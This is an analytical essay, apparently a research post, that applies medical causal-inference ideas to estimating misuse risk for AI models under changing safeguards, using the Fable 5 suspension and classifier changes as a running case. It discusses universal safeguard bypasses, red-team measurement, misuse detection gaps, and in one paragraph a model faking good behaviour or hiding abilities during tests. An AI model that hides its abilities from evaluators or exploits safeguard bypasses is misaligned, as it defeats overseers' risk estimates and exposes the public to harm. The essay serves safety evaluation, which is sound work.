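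None of the published cases involved Fable or Mythos models, apart from one in which somebody used a model's answers to train a rival system without permission. Anthropic says the safeguards on these models greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber work, which may be the reason. But Fable had been public only since June and was suspended for part of that time, and criminals may have preferred models with weaker safeguards. Anthropic may also have missed some cases. If it detects a share q of serious cases, and cases occur independently, finding none is compatible, at the 95% level, with an expected number of up to about 3/q. If q were 20%, the expected number could be as high as about 15.

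There is some evidence that q was well below 1. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method in which Claude briefly assesses a conversation's safety right after each response. Anthropic has used the method since June 2026 and has found large-scale misuse that its other methods had not identified. So the absence of detected cases before June was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. An increase in detected cases after June could also reflect the new method, even if misuse did not increase.

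The method flags 78% of the Fable 5 conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful and 94% of those it labels high priority, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, which can also be wrong. Because of the false positives, the number of flags doesn't show how much misuse there is. If 100 in every million conversations were harmful, the method would flag about 78 of them along with about 10,000 harmless ones.

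Two detection methods can give a rough estimate of how many cases of misuse both have missed. Suppose one finds 60 cases and the other finds 50, with 30 in common. The second method caught half of the cases that the first one found. If it catches half of all cases, there are about 100, and the two methods together found 80 of them, so they missed about 20. The true number missed is likely to be higher, because an attacker who hides well from one method probably hides well from the other.

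Enforcement figures are even weaker evidence about harm. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025. These can include accounts banned for breaking the commercial terms or using Claude from an unsupported region, and one person may have opened many of them. A rise in bans could mean more misuse, better detection or stricter rules. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI published its referral figure without a baseline. Without the number of users or the number of cases that staff reviewed, nobody can tell whether 200 referrals is many or few.

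ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI that could have supported biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped research that could have led to biological weapons. This is evidence that people attempt misuse, so it helps to estimate *a*. It doesn't show that the block prevented an attack, since the people involved might have failed anyway or continued with another model.

### The pneumonia patients

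Even a perfect count of misuse would measure only the risk with safeguards in place, but someone deciding whether to loosen a safeguard needs to know the risk without it. Van Geloven and colleagues discuss a well-known medical example of confusing the two. Researchers built a model to predict which hospital patients with pneumonia were likely to die, aiming to treat low-risk patients at home and admit the others.

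The model predicted a low risk of death for patients with asthma, which was surprising because asthma makes breathing harder. The likely explanation is that hospitals had given these patients intensive care, which kept their risk low. If doctors had sent new asthma patients home because of this prediction, more of them would probably have died than the model predicted, and more than before doctors used the model.

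Van Geloven and colleagues give the pneumonia model as an example of the prediction paradox, because using it would have changed the care its predictions depended on. The model could have predicted deaths under the old care perfectly and still have been dangerous to use for deciding which patients to send home.

The same mistake in AI safety would be to argue that a developer can loosen its safeguards because misuse is rare. Model A leads to 1 serious incident a year with its safeguards and would lead to 20 without them. A hypothetical model C also leads to 1 incident a year with safeguards, but would lead to only 1.2 without them. Removing the safeguards would add 19 incidents a year for A and 0.2 for C, but nobody could predict this difference from data on their current incidents, however much they had.

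A high predicted risk under current care can also mislead people. A doctor may want to treat a high-risk patient more aggressively, but can't tell from the prediction whether that would help. Similarly, if most misuse of a model came through stolen credentials or an unprotected route, a stricter classifier on the public version would inconvenience ordinary users and stop few attackers.

### What would justify loosening a safeguard

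Safeguards have drawbacks, so developers will sometimes have good reason to loosen them. A biology classifier may block vaccine researchers, for example. The Next Web notes that Anthropic has loosened biological safeguards on one of its public models this year. To decide whether to loosen a safeguard K, a developer needs to know how much higher R(s′∖K) would be than R(s′).

The contractor gap is a rare case of people using capable models without the biological classifiers, but the lack of clear misuse in 133 million exchanges doesn't show that the classifiers are unnecessary. At Righetti's rates, 50,000 people would be expected to make almost no attempts in eleven months, whether or not the models could have helped them. The contractors also had assigned work, and most of them presumably didn't know that the classifiers were off. If a developer announced that it was turning the classifiers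 off for the public, some people might come to the model because of it.

Tests of the model without safeguards would be better evidence. Van Geloven and colleagues note that if a patient's risk is low without treatment, the treatment may be unnecessary, however well it works for others. Similarly, if specialists using the model without its biology classifier did no better than with a search engine, the classifier would have little to prevent. This argument depends on strong tests, because a weak test would make even a dangerous model look harmless.

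If the model is capable of harm, the developer can test whether the other safeguards would be enough by removing K, leaving everything else in place and asking the red team to measure E(r) again. In the invented example, the safeguards together triple the time an attacker needs. If the time is still three times as long without K, K adds nothing against this kind of attacker, and the expected number of successes stays at 0.9. If the delay disappears, the number rises to 4.4. The test should also weaken any bans and updates that depend on K.

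Staff could also read a random sample of the requests the classifier blocks and estimate how many came from people with harmful aims. If almost all came from students and researchers, the developer could allow the kinds of request they make and keep blocking the rest. But a sample can miss a few dangerous people among millions of harmless ones, and attackers who expect a block may never send the request. This evidence is therefore more useful for deciding where to narrow the classifier than for deciding whether to remove it.

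The developer could then try the change on a small group of vetted users. If no misuse is detected, that would support giving the same access to similar people, but it would be weak evidence about the risk of giving it to the public. The trial should also last long enough for someone to complete a serious project, because an attack that takes nine months to prepare won't appear in the first few weeks.

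All of this depends on being able to detect misuse after the safeguard is gone. The flag that caused the contractor gap switched off both blocking and logging, so Anthropic had to review the raw transcripts to find out what people had done. A developer that deliberately loosens a classifier can stop it from blocking requests but keep it running, so that it still records the requests it would have blocked.

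## Risk when safeguards start, change or fail after release

Claude Fable 5 had four arrangements of safeguards within sixty days of its release, although people who estimate risk on release day often assume one arrangement for the whole period. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026, suspended it for all users on June 12, restored it with a stricter cyber classifier on July 1, and loosened its biology classifier on August 7.

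Later-safeguard risk covers such cases. Write π for a plan that determines which arrangement is in force at each moment of the horizon. The risk under that plan is

R(π) = E[Y(π)].

A fixed arrangement is a plan in which nothing changes.

### Dates, rules and repairs

In the simplest plan, the model runs under arrangement s₀ until a fixed time v and under s₁ afterwards. For example, identity checks might begin three months after release. The risk is R(s₁) if v is the day of release and R(s₀) if v falls after the horizon.

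A plan can also follow a rule, such as "restrict access within a month of a warning". The start time then depends on events, and in some possible futures the restriction never starts.

In a plan with a failure and a repair, the safeguards work until a bypass appears at time F, and the developer repairs them L months later. The developer has some control over L but little over F. Anyone giving a risk estimate therefore has to state whether it assumes a failure at a chosen time, as in a stress test, or failures as often as they would really happen, as in a forecast.

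Risk under a rule for when to start a safeguard is a different estimand from risk under a fixed start date, even if the average start time is the same. Suppose that a bypass becomes public after either two months or eight, with equal probability, and leads to one serious attack for every month that access stays open. If the developer restricts access one month after the bypass appears, the restriction starts after three months or nine, and there is one attack either way. If the developer instead restricts access after exactly six months, there are four attacks if the bypass came early and none if it came late, an average of two. Over a year, both plans shut out ordinary users for an average of six months, but the fixed date leads to twice as many attacks on average.

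The rule does better only because the developer notices the bypass. A rule that relied on logged misuse would have failed on Anthropic's contractor platforms, where the flag that turned off the classifiers also turned off logging.

The trigger for correcting a deployment also needs exact wording. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, the developer has one month to correct a dangerous deployment, but the paper defines the start of that month in two ways. In the outline, the month begins when the developer sees risk rising towards the threshold, whereas in the full argument it begins when the developer finds that risk is already above the threshold, which would allow up to a month of excessive risk. The outline's version fits the rest of the argument better, because the developer also forecasts risk one month ahead.

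After the June suspension, Anthropic proposed matching the response to the severity of a bypass. It would score how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack would still need, and how easily people could find the technique. For the most severe bypasses, the company would start preliminary countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed the severity. Forecasters who base an estimate on this rule must assume how long attackers would use a bypass before anyone confirmed its severity. Anthropic later published more details and asked for criticism, so forecasters should state which version of the rule they assume.

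### Harm before the safeguard starts

For AI misuse, the equivalent of medicine's while-untreated risk is the harm that occurs before a stated safeguard starts. Van Geloven and colleagues consider the medical version most useful when patients have to wait for a treatment, such as a transplant. Developers may also have to wait for a safeguard. If a company could launch a model in June but its new classifier won't be ready until September, launching in June would add the harm expected before September.

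This number is a misleading measure of how dangerous the model is or how well the safeguard works. A developer could reduce it to zero by starting a useless safeguard on release day, because no later attack would count.

Someone might get the model's help in month one, before the classifier starts, and carry out the attack in month nine. If we count attacks by the date of the harm, this one falls after the classifier started, even though the classifier could not have prevented it. For slow projects, it is better to count attacks by the date the model helped.

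Safeguards can also stop and start again. For patients who go on and off treatment, van Geloven and colleagues suggest extending the while-untreated risk to cover all untreated periods. For a classifier, this would mean counting the harm from every outage. Anthropic considers an outage in which the model answers harmful requests to be somewhat like a period when a universal bypass is available, but worse.

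### Harm or a serious intervention

The composite risk for misuse is the risk that either the stated harm or a serious intervention occurs. The intervention might be a ban for weapons-related use, a referral to the police or the suspension of a whole model.

Composite risk is informative when the intervention probably prevented an imminent attack, or when the harm itself is too rare to count. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a study of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The study's composite outcome included treatments such as blood transfusion and dialysis, because the need for treatment can identify severe illness more clearly than a description of the patient's health. Similarly, bans for weapons-related use could be evidence of serious attempts long before any attack succeeds. One minus the composite risk is the chance of a year with neither a serious attack nor a reason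 to intervene.

But the composite risk also rises when a developer looks harder for misuse. Suppose one developer bans 40 accounts for weapons-related work and no attack follows, while another bans nobody and one attack succeeds. The composite count, which adds bans and successful attacks, is 40 for the careful developer and 1 for the careless one. Using the probability of at least one such ban in a year can also make the result useless, because for a large deployment it may be close to 100% whatever the developer does. A count or a risk per account would be more informative.

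Anthropic suspended Fable 5 although no attack had been reported. According to Anthropic, the US government imposed export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. The order required Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using the model, and since the company couldn't check nationality in real time, it blocked everyone. A composite risk that included suspensions would count this one as an event, three days after Fable 5's release. A reader might take that event as a sign of serious misuse, although less capable models could find the same flaws.

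To decide whether to start a safeguard, a developer should compare the total risk under different plans, such as starting now and starting in three months. Neither the composite risk nor the harm before the safeguard starts can guide this decision, because both depend on when the safeguard would start anyway.

### A bypass that appears after release

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* simulates the sudden failure of a model's safeguards. At random times, simulated novices begin attempts to cause large-scale harm, and the safeguards slow them down. At a chosen moment, a universal bypass appears. This is a simple method that gets the model to answer any request as fully as it would without safeguards. The researchers ran the simulation many times and recorded how often attempts succeeded.

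The yearly risk levels off once the model has been available for many months, then climbs to a higher plateau after the safeguards are bypassed. With the researchers' example settings, risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a developer that responds within one month acts in time. If the developer can't repair the safeguards that quickly, it can restrict access to the model.

Risk rises gradually because attackers need time to use the bypass. A person whose attempt has reached a 2% chance of success moves to the point on the unsafeguarded curve where the chance is also 2%, and makes faster progress from there. The printed pseudo-code appears to get this step wrong by adding the chance of success from before the bypass to a figure that already includes it, so the person's chance would jump at once from 2% to 4%. If the researchers used the same code for their plot, they overstated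 the risk after the bypass, and the delay under their assumptions would be longer than three months.

The simulation assumes that the bypass removes the safeguards' effect completely. This is cautious, since Anthropic found that most of the bypasses it knew of made the model's answers worse. Complete bypasses also seem hard to find. In over 1,700 hours of testing for *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model gives. However, the American think tank CNAS (2026) notes that testers found narrower bypasses, and that the UK AI Security Institute developed a more powerful attack method the following month.

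The simulation also assumes that a person's rate of progress depends only on their current chance of success and the model they can use. But someone who has barely started and someone who has finished everything except one blocked step might both have a 2% chance of success. A bypass could help the second person almost immediately, but the simulation moves both forward at the same rate.

Finally, the simulation assumes that the bypass doesn't change how many people try or when they start. The safety case relies on expert judgement that all three assumptions are conservative, but this one is hard to defend. News of a working bypass could attract people who had thought the project hopeless, and risk would then cross the threshold sooner.

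### When attackers need only days

A one-month response is fast enough only if attackers need the model for more than a month. The researchers accept that it would be too slow if a bypass let someone cause large-scale harm within days. They leave such threats, which might include some cyberattacks, as an open question.

For biological weapons, Anthropic expects that non-experts would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. Whether a later restriction stops an attacker depends on how long they need the model, which may be much less time than the whole project takes. If one session is enough to produce a usable plan, restricting access a month later won't stop the attacker, even if the laboratory work takes another year. Anthropic thinks brief help is unlikely to be enough but isn't confident, and would have less faith in its safeguards if it were. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi,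 finds it plausible that an attacker could be stuck on only a few problems, and that a single conversation could make a large difference.

The risk from bypasses also depends on how long an attacker needs help. Anthropic predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal bypasses would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, which allows up to 73 days a year. If those were scattered single days, someone who needed steady help would keep losing access, but if they fell in one ten-week stretch, the same person might get everything they needed. A single day could be enough for an attack that needs only an afternoon of help. A risk estimate should therefore account for the number and length of safeguard failures as well as their share of the year.

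As of February 2026, Anthropic was aware of no publicly known universal bypass since it introduced its upgraded classifiers in May 2025, which was better than it had forecast. But the bypasses that testers reported privately had taken longer to repair than the company had hoped.

### The August change to Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology requests, including many that were probably harmless. This let the company release the model for other uses while it worked on a more precise classifier. For the August 7 update, it rewrote the blocking rules, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new data. In its tests, biology requests went to the weaker fallback model about 85% less often. Fable 5 could now answer many more questions about symptoms, lab results and clinical care, but requests involving virology, toxicology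 or molecular design still went to the fallback.

Anthropic reduced its safeguards after the June launch, much as a medical trial might reduce a drug's dose during follow-up. The table shows what this would mean for four hypothetical estimates made at launch, each covering twelve months.

| What someone estimated in June | Whether it still applies after August 7 |
|---|---|
| Risk with no biology classifier all year | Yes, because the update changed the classifier and not the model |
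| Risk with the launch-day classifier all year | Only as a hypothetical risk, because users now meet a different classifier |
| Risk under Anthropic's policy, including planned improvements | Yes, if the forecast allowed for a change like this |
| Time a red team needs to get past the biology classifier | No, the red team has to test the new one |

Excluding the suspension, the public used Fable 5 with its launch-day biology classifier for about 40 days. A twelve-month forecast that assumed this classifier throughout would have matched the actual safeguards for about a ninth of that period.

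The 85% figure does not measure a change in risk. If every request the update let through was harmless, risk might not have changed. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally blocks requests for harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement gives no figure for how often the classifier misses them.

Risk could also rise if the safety margin around biology narrows. In June, Anthropic used the term "safety margin" for the harmless requests that its cyber classifiers block. A weak bypass may get an attacker into this margin but no further. With a narrower margin, a bypass of the same strength might let the attacker obtain dangerous help, even if the classifier recognises openly harmful requests as well as before. A more accurate classifier could offset this, which is another reason to repeat the red-team test.

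In over 99% of cases, the July cyber classifier blocked the technique that Amazon had reported, but it also flagged more harmless coding requests. By August, "Fable 5 with safeguards" therefore meant a model with stricter cyber protection and looser biology protection than in June.

Published ratings can be out of date for the same reason. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's August risk report came out on August 14 but covered only the period up to July 15. A reader that week could easily have assumed that its "low" rating for chemical and biological weapons reflected the new classifier.

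### Why forecasts need a stable policy

A forecast of deployed-safeguard risk can remain valid when the safeguards change, if the developer keeps responding to similar events in the same way. Suppose a new universal bypass appears, on average, ten months after the last repair. If the developer repairs each one within a week, a bypass is available about 2% of the time. If staff cuts lengthen each repair to two months, that rises to about 17%. A red team testing the classifier on release day would get the same result in both cases, so the forecast also has to assume how quickly the developer will make future repairs.

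Van Geloven and colleagues point out that in medicine, treatment policy has to be stable within each group of patients that the model distinguishes. An AI developer might keep the same rules for the public while exempting many more biologists. In February, Anthropic expected to grant more exemptions over time, and it has since introduced a verification program that gives life scientists more permissive safeguards. A forecast based on the old number of exempt users would miss this change.

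Policies other than the developer's also matter. The June suspension followed a government order, so even complete knowledge of Anthropic's own rules would not have been enough to predict it.

### Hosted models and released weights

Developers can restrict a hosted model after release because it runs on computers that they or their partners control. Anthropic cut off everyone's access to Fable 5 in less than a day.

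Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. The developer can stop offering the file or publish a safer version, but anyone with the old copy can keep using it. The only developer safeguards that apply to these users are those built into the weights before release. A risk estimate would therefore be too low if it assumed that the developer could restrict their access within a month of a warning.

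Suppose two developers release equally capable models, one hosted and one with open weights. Six months later, somebody discovers a way to misuse both, and each is then used in one attack a month. If the host restricts access within a month, its model is used in only one attack. The open model is used in six attacks in the first year and twelve in the second, unless other defences improve. A risk estimate that covers only the first year would leave out most of the difference between the two models.

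The calculation in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* covers only hosted models. For open-weight models, the paper mentions a different argument, that they could offset their danger by making society more resilient, for example by helping defenders find and fix software flaws. Such defences can start after release, but they depend on other people and may take years. Anthropic also considers robust defences much harder to build against biological and chemical weapons than against cyberattacks.

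Restricting a hosted model can't take back answers that attackers already have, and they may switch to an open model that is nearly as good. It can also hurt defenders. The June suspension cut off the organisations that were using Mythos 5 for cyber defence, and only some American ones had regained access by June 30. A host that expects such harm may hesitate to act on a warning, so an estimate should use the response time that is likely in practice, even if the developer has promised a faster one.

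## Where the causal assumptions of medicine fail for AI models

Nobody can directly observe no-safeguard risk or most later-safeguard risks, because they describe what would happen if the developer had used different safeguards or none. Medical researchers can't directly observe untreated risk either. To infer it from patient records, they have to assume consistency, exchangeability, positivity and no interference. No interference means that one patient's treatment doesn't change another patient's outcome, which is so plausible for most drugs that researchers rarely discuss it. All four assumptions are harder to defend for AI misuse.

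### Consistency: what "no safeguards" means in a trial

Keogh and Van Geloven write consistency as T = T(a) for anyone who followed treatment strategy a. This holds only if a means the same thing in the data and in the prediction. In medicine it usually does, because a statin tablet in a trial is much like one from a pharmacy. Van Geloven and colleagues consider the assumption "typically not prohibitive".

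"No safeguards" is a less uniform treatment. In the Active Site trial, participants used models with the safety classifiers off, but the organisers had approved this, paid them by the hour and gave them a working laboratory, so they had no reason to hide anything. An attacker using an unprotected public model might avoid direct questions for fear that somebody was reading the logs, or might work much harder than a paid participant. Both situations count as "no safeguards", and the model could help more in either one.

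Trial participants also differ from real attackers, which would matter even if their circumstances were identical. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run trials of how much AI helps people. Seven of the 16 studies they discussed dealt with worst-case misuse. Researchers can't recruit real attackers for those studies, so they recruit students or professionals, whose motives and constraints are different. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* partly addresses this by requiring testers who are more skilled than the expected attackers and earn large sums for success. But testers can't break the law, so experts have to estimate how much illegal methods would help someone get round a ban.

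Treatments also change during a study. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse many more requests after an update, although its name hadn't changed. If an update reaches only some participants, the comparison between groups may be unfair. If it reaches the whole model group at once, the comparison is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing system. In the Active Site trial, which ran from June 26 to August 22, 2025, Hong and colleagues gave the whole model group GPT-5 on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, so the result doesn't measure the effect of any single model.

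METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted four frontier model launches during that trial. Publication adds delay. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial of a medical language model tested a model released 21 months before the study appeared. For the median preprint, the gap was three months. Claude Fable 5 had four arrangements of safeguards in its first sixty days, so a trial published 21 months after a model's release would describe safeguards that were no longer in use.

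*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the model version for the whole study. The experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed want developers to guarantee that the version stays fixed, and to label the full configuration as well as the model. Fixing the version restores consistency for the version tested, but people making decisions usually want to know about the current version. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quick tests that developers run on every model still predict what people can do with it. The proposal covers only releases that a developer can partly reverse by tightening safeguards, which excludes open-weight models.

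A pill can't react to being in a trial, but a model might behave differently if it detects a test. The safety case therefore includes a claim that the model behaves the same way in tests and in deployment. The hypothetical developer in the safety case dismisses the possibility that the model fakes good behaviour, partly because models at the time didn't seem able to do so reliably enough to survive safety testing. That argument gets weaker as models improve, and a developer would have to make it again for each new model. If a model hides an ability during tests, the estimated risk will be too low both with and without safeguards. Developers can compare refusal rates in tests with those in real conversations, but this would not reveal an ability that the model never shows.

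### Exchangeability: why strong safeguards can look harmful

PREDICT, a model built from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, estimates a person's five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. One of its inputs is whether the person takes blood-pressure medication. Van Geloven and colleagues applied it to a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes the medication, and it estimated her risk at 15%. When they changed only the medication input to "no", the estimate fell to 11%.

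This is not a reason for her to stop taking the drugs. As in Jane's case, people who take them tend to be at higher risk already, for example because of an earlier diagnosis of high blood pressure, which PREDICT leaves out. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication.

AI developers likewise give their strongest safeguards to the models that most need them. Anthropic, for example, reserves its ASL-3 protections for its more capable models. The table shows how this could mislead someone who compared misuse across models.

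| Invented model | Yearly incidents with basic safeguards | Yearly incidents with strong safeguards | Safeguards in use | Incidents on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less capable | 2 | 1 | Basic | 2 |
| More capable | 40 | 8 | Strong | 8 |

Strong safeguards would halve the incidents for one model and cut them by 80% for the other. But the records contain only the last column, where the model with strong safeguards has four times as many incidents as the other.

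Leaving out the treated cases doesn't solve the problem. Van Geloven and colleagues explain that a version of PREDICT built only from people not taking the medication would again estimate the woman's risk at around 11%, because those people are relatively healthy. Similarly, an analyst who studied only models with basic safeguards would expect about 2 incidents from the more capable model without its strong safeguards, when the true number is 40.

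A better approach is to compare models of similar ability. This works only if the analyst's measure of ability reflects what the developers were responding to when they added safeguards, which may include private test results. The analyst must also avoid adjusting for consequences of the safeguards. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a British study of Covid-19 in which smokers appeared less likely to die. One likely reason is that the analysis adjusted for respiratory diseases, which smoking can cause, and so removed part of smoking's harm from the estimate. Adjusting for the number of harmful requests each model answers would similarly hide the benefit of safeguards, because safeguards work by reducing that number.

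Records of successful attacks can also mislead because the attackers who get past strong safeguards are mostly skilled. The successful attacks on a well-protected model may therefore do more damage on average than those on a poorly protected one, even if its safeguards stop most attacks. Similarly, among people with heart disease, those with obesity sometimes appear to survive better, possibly because the others developed the disease from more dangerous causes.

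### What randomised trials fix

Randomisation removes confounding at the start of a study, because chance decides who gets the model. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes how early research on AI and biological weapons moved towards randomisation. In a 2023 exercise, three small groups of students used language models to plan an attack, and the researchers concluded that the models would make dangerous pathogens widely accessible. With no comparison group, they could not tell how much the students would have found online anyway. RAND, an American research institute, then randomly assigned 45 people to use either the internet alone or the internet with a model, and found no significant difference between the plans made with and without a model. The models in both studies are long out of date, but studies of newer models still need a comparison group.

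These trials randomise access to a model rather than safeguards. In the Active Site trial, one group had models without classifiers and the other had no models, so the trial could not show how much harm classifiers prevent. Measuring that would require a third group that had models with classifiers and tried to get past them as persistently as real attackers would.

Randomisation also doesn't guarantee that the groups stay comparable. When Hong and colleagues counted everyone in the trial, 68.8% of the model group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. When they excluded the 25 people who had missed too many sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The second comparison may better reflect determined users, but it isn't fair if struggling participants were more likely to drop out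 of one group than the other.

### Positivity: users whom nobody has observed without safeguards

Positivity requires every relevant kind of person to have some chance of receiving each treatment. A randomised trial meets this condition by design, as *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) notes, because the chance of treatment doesn't depend on a participant's characteristics. Outside trials, researchers can give untreated patients extra weight to represent similar treated ones, but only if such untreated patients exist.

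Developers rarely offer their most capable models to the general public without safeguards, so there is usually no data from such use to weight. Collecting more data won't help, because the gap results from policy rather than chance. Vetted users do get fewer safeguards, but even a million incident-free conversations with them would include none with the anonymous users the developer would have turned away.

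Medical researchers have made a similar mistake. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of models that predict death among patients on a machine that takes over the work of the heart or lungs. All 58 studies in the review included only patients who received this treatment, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help decide which new patients should start it.

Older data can partly make up for the lack of current data on use without safeguards. Before a treatment exists, every patient goes without it, and similarly, the public used earlier language models before developers added classifiers. But those models were also weaker, so applying their records to current models requires assuming how much misuse rises with ability. Open-weight models provide evidence about unprotected public use at their own level of ability, but not for stronger models.

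Another option is to change the question to one the data can answer, such as the risk of exempting more biologists like those already exempt. Paskov and colleagues also report a suggestion to learn from phased launches. If a company gives some customers a new product first because of limited computing capacity, the early and late groups may be similar enough to compare. A developer could similarly loosen a classifier for a random tenth of accounts. This would be responsible only if the developer already believed the change was fairly safe, so the method is hardest to justify where the risk is most uncertain.

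### Interference: when a bypass spreads

A patient's potential outcomes normally depend only on that patient's own treatment. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* also gives the assumption for cases where people affect each other, in which person i's outcome depends on everyone's treatment:

Yᵢ = Yᵢ(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ).

An isolated user has two potential outcomes, one with safeguards and one without. If 20 users can affect one another, each user has 2²⁰ potential outcomes, more than a million, because each outcome can depend on which of the 20 have safeguards.

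Vaccine researchers have long worked with interference, because vaccinated people also protect their neighbours. *Herd immunity conferred by killed oral cholera vaccines in Bangladesh* (Ali, Emch and colleagues, 2005) reports cholera rates among people who received a placebo in a vaccine trial. About 7 in 1,000 caught cholera where vaccine coverage was lowest, compared with about 1.5 in 1,000 where it was highest. Comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated neighbours in a high-coverage area would therefore miss much of the vaccine's effect.

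Hudgens and Halloran (2008), in *Toward Causal Inference with Interference*, distinguish several effects of vaccination. The direct effect is the effect of a person's own vaccination when everyone else's status stays the same. The indirect effect is the effect of other people's vaccinations on someone whose own status stays the same. The overall effect is the effect of a change in coverage on the whole population. To estimate these effects, researchers can randomly assign whole villages to high or low coverage, then randomly choose who in each village receives the vaccine.

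Suppose an AI deployment has 4 serious incidents a year with a classifier on for everyone. The developer turns the classifier off for a random half of accounts. Some people in that half pass on what they learn to people in the other half, and each half then has 10 incidents a year. When the developer compares the two halves, the classifier appears to do nothing, although total incidents have risen from 4 to 20. The developer needs the overall effect, which it can estimate only by comparing the whole deployment with itself before the change or with a similar deployment elsewhere.

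The village design is hard to copy because it needs groups that rarely affect each other. A safeguard bypass posted online can reach users everywhere within hours. Private deployments inside separate companies come closer to meeting this condition, but their users differ from the public.

Interference can also reduce risk. The developer in the safety case retrains its models on the bypasses it detects, so a careless attacker who triggers detection makes the model safer for everyone, much as a vaccinated person helps protect their neighbours from infection.

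In uplift trials, interference usually makes the model look less useful than it is. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI, notes that people in a comparison group may use commercial AI tools after hours, or get indirect help by talking to other participants. People in a drug trial usually can't buy the experimental drug. Hong and colleagues kept the groups in separate rooms and blocked AI sites on the study's devices and network. Four of the 76 people in the internet group still admitted to occasionally using AI for study help, and leaving them out didn't change any conclusions. Others may have used it without admitting it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends matching the unit of randomisation to the way people interact, for example by assigning whole classes instead of individual students.

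### Testing the safety case's assumptions

The calculation in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* depends on six assumptions about attackers, which the developer has to make conservative. The table shows how each assumption might fail.

| The calculation assumes that… | How this could fail | Likely error in the risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Success takes at least two weeks | A capable model speeds up the work | Too low |
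| A fixed number of attempts occur each year, spread evenly | A new model or bypass attracts people, or safeguards put them off | Either direction |
| Attempts are independent | Many attackers use the same bypass | Very bad years seem too rare |
| The model affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | The model also makes attacks more damaging | Too low |
| Attackers make the same requests in the same order, with or without safeguards | They use the model for what it will answer and find the rest elsewhere | Too low |
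| Attackers make a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from more | Someone with a short-lived bypass collects many answers at once | Too low |

Independence matters less for the expected number of attacks than it might seem. Averages add up in the same way whether or not the attempts are linked, as long as each attempt's chance of success allows for shared bypasses. In the invented example used earlier for deployed-safeguard risk, 100 attempts a year led to 0.9 successes with safeguards and 4.4 without. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a public bypass defeats the safeguards for the whole year. The expected number of successes is

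0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 4.4 = 1.25.

With the shared bypass, about 5% of years would have five or more successes, compared with about 1% if attempts were independent and the average number of successes were the same. Expected harm would be equal in the two cases, so a safety threshold based on it would not distinguish them, but the difference would matter to a government preparing for several attacks at once.

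The paper assumes that people will find and share bypasses after release. Its red team keeps working during deployment and is allowed to search the internet and black markets for them. This keeps the estimate up to date, but an estimate made on release day still needs an allowance for bypasses that nobody has found yet.

The fixed number of attempts is harder to make conservative. In the same example, the model's uplift was 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45 successes a year. Suppose the model also makes attacks seem more achievable, so that 150 people try instead of 100. The uplift is then 1.35 − 0.45 = 0.9, twice as much. Using 150 attempts both with and without the model would still underestimate the uplift, at 1.35 − 0.675, or about 0.68, because it also raises the risk without the model. The conservative choice is a high number of attempts with the model and a low number without it.

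The assumption that requests stay the same is easier to relax. In the safety case, the red team can make requests in any order and use other AI models, as real attackers could. But it works from a fixed set of requests that experts chose to represent one route to harm. If the safeguards block that route well, attackers may choose another. The paper acknowledges that its method is harder to apply when there are many routes, and suggests testing tasks that are especially easy or close to harmless uses. If attackers can't get help with those, they probably can't get help with other tasks.

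### Attackers who respond to the defence

Risk analysts had a similar argument about terrorism. In 2008 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the government's bioterrorism risk assessment, which gave fixed probabilities to the choices terrorists might make. The committee objected that terrorists are intelligent adversaries who adjust their plans to the defences they face.

Suppose 9 of 10 attackers prefer route A, where 50% of attempts succeed, and one prefers route B, where 40% succeed. The expected number of successes is 4.5 + 0.4 = 4.9. A safeguard then closes route A completely. If the attackers' choices were fixed, only 0.4 expected successes would remain, a reduction of 92%. If everyone moved to route B, there would be 4 expected successes, a reduction of 18%.

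Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, add that the probability of an attack depends on what the attacker knows, which may include the defender's own risk assessment. This problem resembles medicine's prediction paradox but is worse for misuse, because attackers respond to a prediction by trying to cause the harm, while doctors try to prevent it. If a developer published which attack route it considered least likely and therefore guarded least, attackers could become more likely to use that route.

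Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended the older methods in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They argued that probabilities are still useful for terrorism if analysts combine them with other tools, such as game theory, which models each side's best response to the other. Assuming that attackers' choices are fixed makes safeguards look too effective. Assuming that every attacker finds the best remaining route probably makes them look too weak, because real attackers have habits, limited skills and poor information. An analyst can calculate a figure under each assumption, here 0.4 and 4, and then judge where the true value is likely to lie between them.

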